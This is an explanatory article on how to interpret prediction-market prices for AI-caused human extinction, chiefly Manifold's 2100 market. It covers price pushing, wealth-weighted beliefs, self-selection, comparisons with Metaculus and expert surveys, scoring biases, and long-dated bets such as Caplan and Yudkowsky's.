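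A push can also succeed without lasting, because an article that quotes the pushed price still shows it after the price has moved back. The attack on Bush's price in October 2004 cost about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, whereas a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000, according to Rhode and Strumpf. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examined 44,976 price moves of at least five points in which the trading ran heavily in one direction. In the days after such a move, news articles quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. Journalists may have been responding to the same news as the traders, so this doesn't establish that the moves caused the coverage.

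Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that it takes $0.7 million to $1 million in trades to move a Polymarket price by five points and get the press to quote it. The ten-point push in the example above costs M167, or $1.67 at the price Manifold charged for mana during the experiment.

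## The case for reading the price as an opinion poll, and how to do it

If most traders use an extinction market to state their honest opinion, the 14% price on the 2100 market summarises what several hundred people believe about AI.

On LessWrong, one commenter objected to this reading because an extinction market can only resolve one way, so readers should assume a heavy skew in that direction. A defender answered that the prices are close to the 5 to 10% found in expert surveys, and that most people probably answer in good faith because the money isn't real. The defender also cited a Metaculus study which found that about ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of a large crowd. The reply was that a "weirdly weighted" poll has lost everything that in theory makes a market better than a survey, so readers might as well use the survey. A commenter on the post where Kendiukhov advertised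 his doom markets likewise called them "mana-weighted polls".

### What weighting by mana does

Suppose traders bet as if both outcomes would pay, and have the logarithmic utility described earlier. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q* and sees a price of *p* will want *w*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) YES shares, or that number of NO shares if the result is negative. Leaving aside the market maker's own reserve, YES and NO purchases balance when:

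*p* = Σ*wq* / Σ*w*

The price is then the average belief, weighted by wealth. If nine users with M1,000 each put the probability at 5% and one user with M9,000 puts it at 30%, the price is 17.5%. A poll that counted them equally would have a mean of 7.5% and a median of 5%.

On an election market, this weighting is useful because good forecasters accumulate mana. But a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum lists ways to accumulate mana on Manifold without forecasting well, such as asking popular questions or reacting first to public news. The post also reports that Manifold did worse in a forecasting contest than a plain average of the same number of individual predictions. On an extinction market, a trader's weight also depends on how much mana they are willing to give up to express their view, which favours advocates.

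How closely Manifold's price matches expert surveys depends on which average one uses. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question on whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. Manifold's 14% is close to the mean and nearly three times the median. The mean is the fairer comparison for a price that works like an average, but the researchers' question was broader because it had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but lose control.

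Agreement with surveys would also be stronger evidence if traders hadn't read them. DismalScientist (2024) created a Manifold market on whether the next survey of this kind would show a median above 5% for extremely bad outcomes. An automated trader cited the 2023 median of 5% while betting NO. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A trading program built on such a model would add a vote to an extinction market but little independent opinion.

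### Who the traders are

Manifold's traders are self-selected, and many come from communities where AI risk is a familiar subject. Kendiukhov looked for traders on LessWrong, and grants from funders aligned with effective altruism paid for much of Manifold's charity programme. Some traders work in AI, and a user who bet on AI news in 2023 said people in the field were noticeably more common among YES buyers than NO buyers.

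Self-selection can greatly change a poll's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event a question adapted from one put to AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was between 40 and 60%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the researchers answered, but the paper gives self-selection as a likely reason for the gap between the audience's answers and the researchers'.

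If the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by their mana, a price of 14% could mean that everyone believes 14%, or that a fifth of the mana belongs to people who believe 50% and the rest to people who believe 5%. Optimists may also be underrepresented, because someone who finds the question silly has little reason to tie up mana until 2100.

### Metaculus and the forecasting panels

The table compares the 14% in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, the third-party listing, with other estimates. The estimates from panels of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) are medians.

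| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders, June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2025 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 2% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2025 | Humans go extinct from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| Experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
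| Experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years. That is lower than Manifold's price for extinction, a much narrower event that should be less likely. Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. In the same survey, their median was 70% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts.

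The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. It ended in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

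The closest match to the 2100 market is a Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). It had only 76 forecasters, while about 1,700 had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). The first question's forecast may be higher because different people answered it, or because it also counts outcomes in which a few thousand people survive and the population recovers.

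Metaculus forecasters receive scores and don't stake money, so they can correct a forecast for 2100 without locking up funds for decades. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who reports a probability *q* of extinction scores ln(1 − *q*) if humanity survives, which is highest when *q* is zero. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to receive a bad score. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore answer zero, whatever they believe. Metaculus asks people to report their true beliefs on such questions, but it can't penalise those who don't.

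Manifold has the same downward bias, but the long wait for a payout also discourages traders from correcting prices that are too high. Identical crowds could therefore produce a higher number on Manifold than on Metaculus. Manifold has also stopped users from betting below 1%, so an extinction market could not show 0.38% even if every trader believed it.

### An AI market that soon paid

Manifold's market on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement shows how informed people trade when a market will pay out soon. On May 20 a user called Quinesweeper, who knew a statement was coming, opened markets on whether it would appear by the end of May, June or July. According to Manifold's account, the May market started at 50% and traders quickly bid it down to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere, who suspected a statement was coming, bought YES with bets of around M300. Each bet made the price jump,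 but other traders pushed it back down.

By May 23 several users knew the release date and were buying heavily. Some of them filled the comments with jokes, which made the price look like a prank, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying shares cheaply. The price settled near 50%. Katja Grace, a researcher who had signed the statement, waited until it was public and then, on May 30, bought enough shares to raise the price from 59% to 92%. The market resolved YES ten days after it opened.

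The informed buyers won mana from the people who had bet against them. jack, one of Manifold's best traders, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but still thought a statement by the end of May was only 55% likely. He bet NO on that market and lost a sizeable sum.

Firstuserhere's purchases would look like an advocate's on a chart, with a sudden rise in the price followed by a fall as other traders responded. The fall didn't mean that the purchases were uninformed. Some of the best-informed buyers were deliberately holding back, so the flat price near 50% didn't mean that traders had reached a consensus either. The statement's publication settled who had been right, but nothing comparable happens on an extinction market before the deadline.

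Suppose the 2100 market had jumped in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Some traders might have bought because the warning changed their minds, and others because they saw a larger audience for their message. The price chart would look the same whichever motive drove the buying.

### Reading the 2100 market

The first step is to check the market's wording. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The title of the 2100 market covers only extinction, but traders who don't read closely may answer the broader question. A careful reader would also check the creator's description for how the market resolves if a few people survive, or if a person uses AI as a weapon.

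A price that reflects real forecasts should also rise as the deadline moves further away. In early 2025, Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12 and 13%. Traders may have believed that nearly all the danger comes before 2060, but it is at least as likely that they have one gut feeling about doom and apply it to any distant date. By contrast, the median forecast of an AI catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, assuming rapid progress, was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

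The 2100 market has 814 traders, an unusually large sample for Manifold, but how far one person can move the price depends on the market's liquidity. If the usual subsidy of M4,820 were the entire reserve, added as equal numbers of YES and NO shares, a bet of about M390 on YES would raise the price from 14% to 19%. Another trader would have to bet about M1,990 on NO to bring it back. The actual amounts could be higher or lower, since users can add liquidity and limit orders absorb some bets.

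The next step is to find the largest holders by adding up each account's purchases and sales from the public list of bets. If three accounts hold most of the YES shares, the price reflects those three people more than the other 811. Large standing orders at a single price are especially worth checking. A holder's comments and other bets may show whether they believe the number.

Anyone reading the price as an opinion poll should trace any recent jump to the bets behind it. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is an extreme example. When it had eight traders and M446 of total trading, OpenAI stood at 24%. By the time Manifold listed a ninth trader, total trading had risen by only M50, but OpenAI's price had doubled to 48%. A few small bets, possibly all by one person, caused that change, so it is weak evidence of a shift in opinion about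 OpenAI.

Finally, related prices should be consistent with each other. In early 2025, one set of Manifold markets gave an AI disaster a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the second price should have been at least as high. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

A less obvious check is whether conditional prices are consistent with each other. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* prices the chance that AI will cut the population below 5,000 by 2100, under various assumptions. The price is 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance must be between 5% and 13%. The price is also 45% if people shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if they don't, so the overall chance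 must be between 13% and 45%. Only 13% fits both ranges, and only if the revenue growth is certain and a shutdown is impossible. Few people would believe both, though the market has only two traders.

### Questions and bets that can pay both sides

A market on a smaller disaster avoids most of the anthropic bias, because nearly all the traders would survive to collect. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* is a market on when AI will kill at least a million people through actions its operators didn't expect. Its prices add up to 36% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It is a very small poll, with eight traders and M338 of total trading, and bets on its later dates tie up traders' stakes for decades, as they would in an extinction market.

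Even a heavily traded market on whether AI will kill a million people wouldn't show how likely it is to kill everyone. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity a 50% chance of going on to kill 95%, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 15% to 87.5%. A low price on smaller disasters also doesn't contradict people who expect AI to kill everyone at once, without a smaller disaster first.

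In the Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, Isaac King promises to poll experts in 2100 on the risk that people should have assigned in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market stands at 38%, with 17 traders. Traders on both sides can collect because the market resolves only if someone is alive to run the poll.

One user objected that "the hindsight bias will be enormous", since the experts will know that humanity survived. Another replied that people have managed to estimate the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without so much bias. But even unbiased experts would give a low number on average. Suppose the correct assessment in 2023 was equally likely to be 10% or 90%, which averages 50%. Humanity is nine times as likely to survive in the first case, so the average among surviving worlds is 18%. Traders also have to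 wait until 2100 for their mana.

DismalScientist's market on the next expert survey should pay out much sooner and doesn't depend on anyone's survival. It openly forecasts opinion, which is all an extinction market's price has to reflect if it is read as a poll. However, DismalScientist extended the deadline to wait for a 2024 survey whose results hadn't been published.

Bets that pay the pessimist in advance reveal less about extinction than they seem to. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him an inflation-adjusted $200 in 2030 if Caplan wins. Yudkowsky wins only if AI outside human control ends the world, so Caplan wins even if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end it. Each man's heirs take over his side of the bet.

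Caplan described this as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation would also escape repayment, and would pay less interest. The chance of extinction affects both debts equally, so it gives no reason to prefer the bet. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had proposed it partly as a joke, hoping to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

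Caplan's 2026 bet with Colburn doubles the money in less than four years, which amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19%. Colburn made a larger bet in 2024, when an opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colburn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Commenters said a loan would probably be cheaper. Colburn said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that his major motivation was "signalling", or showing how serious he was about the risk.
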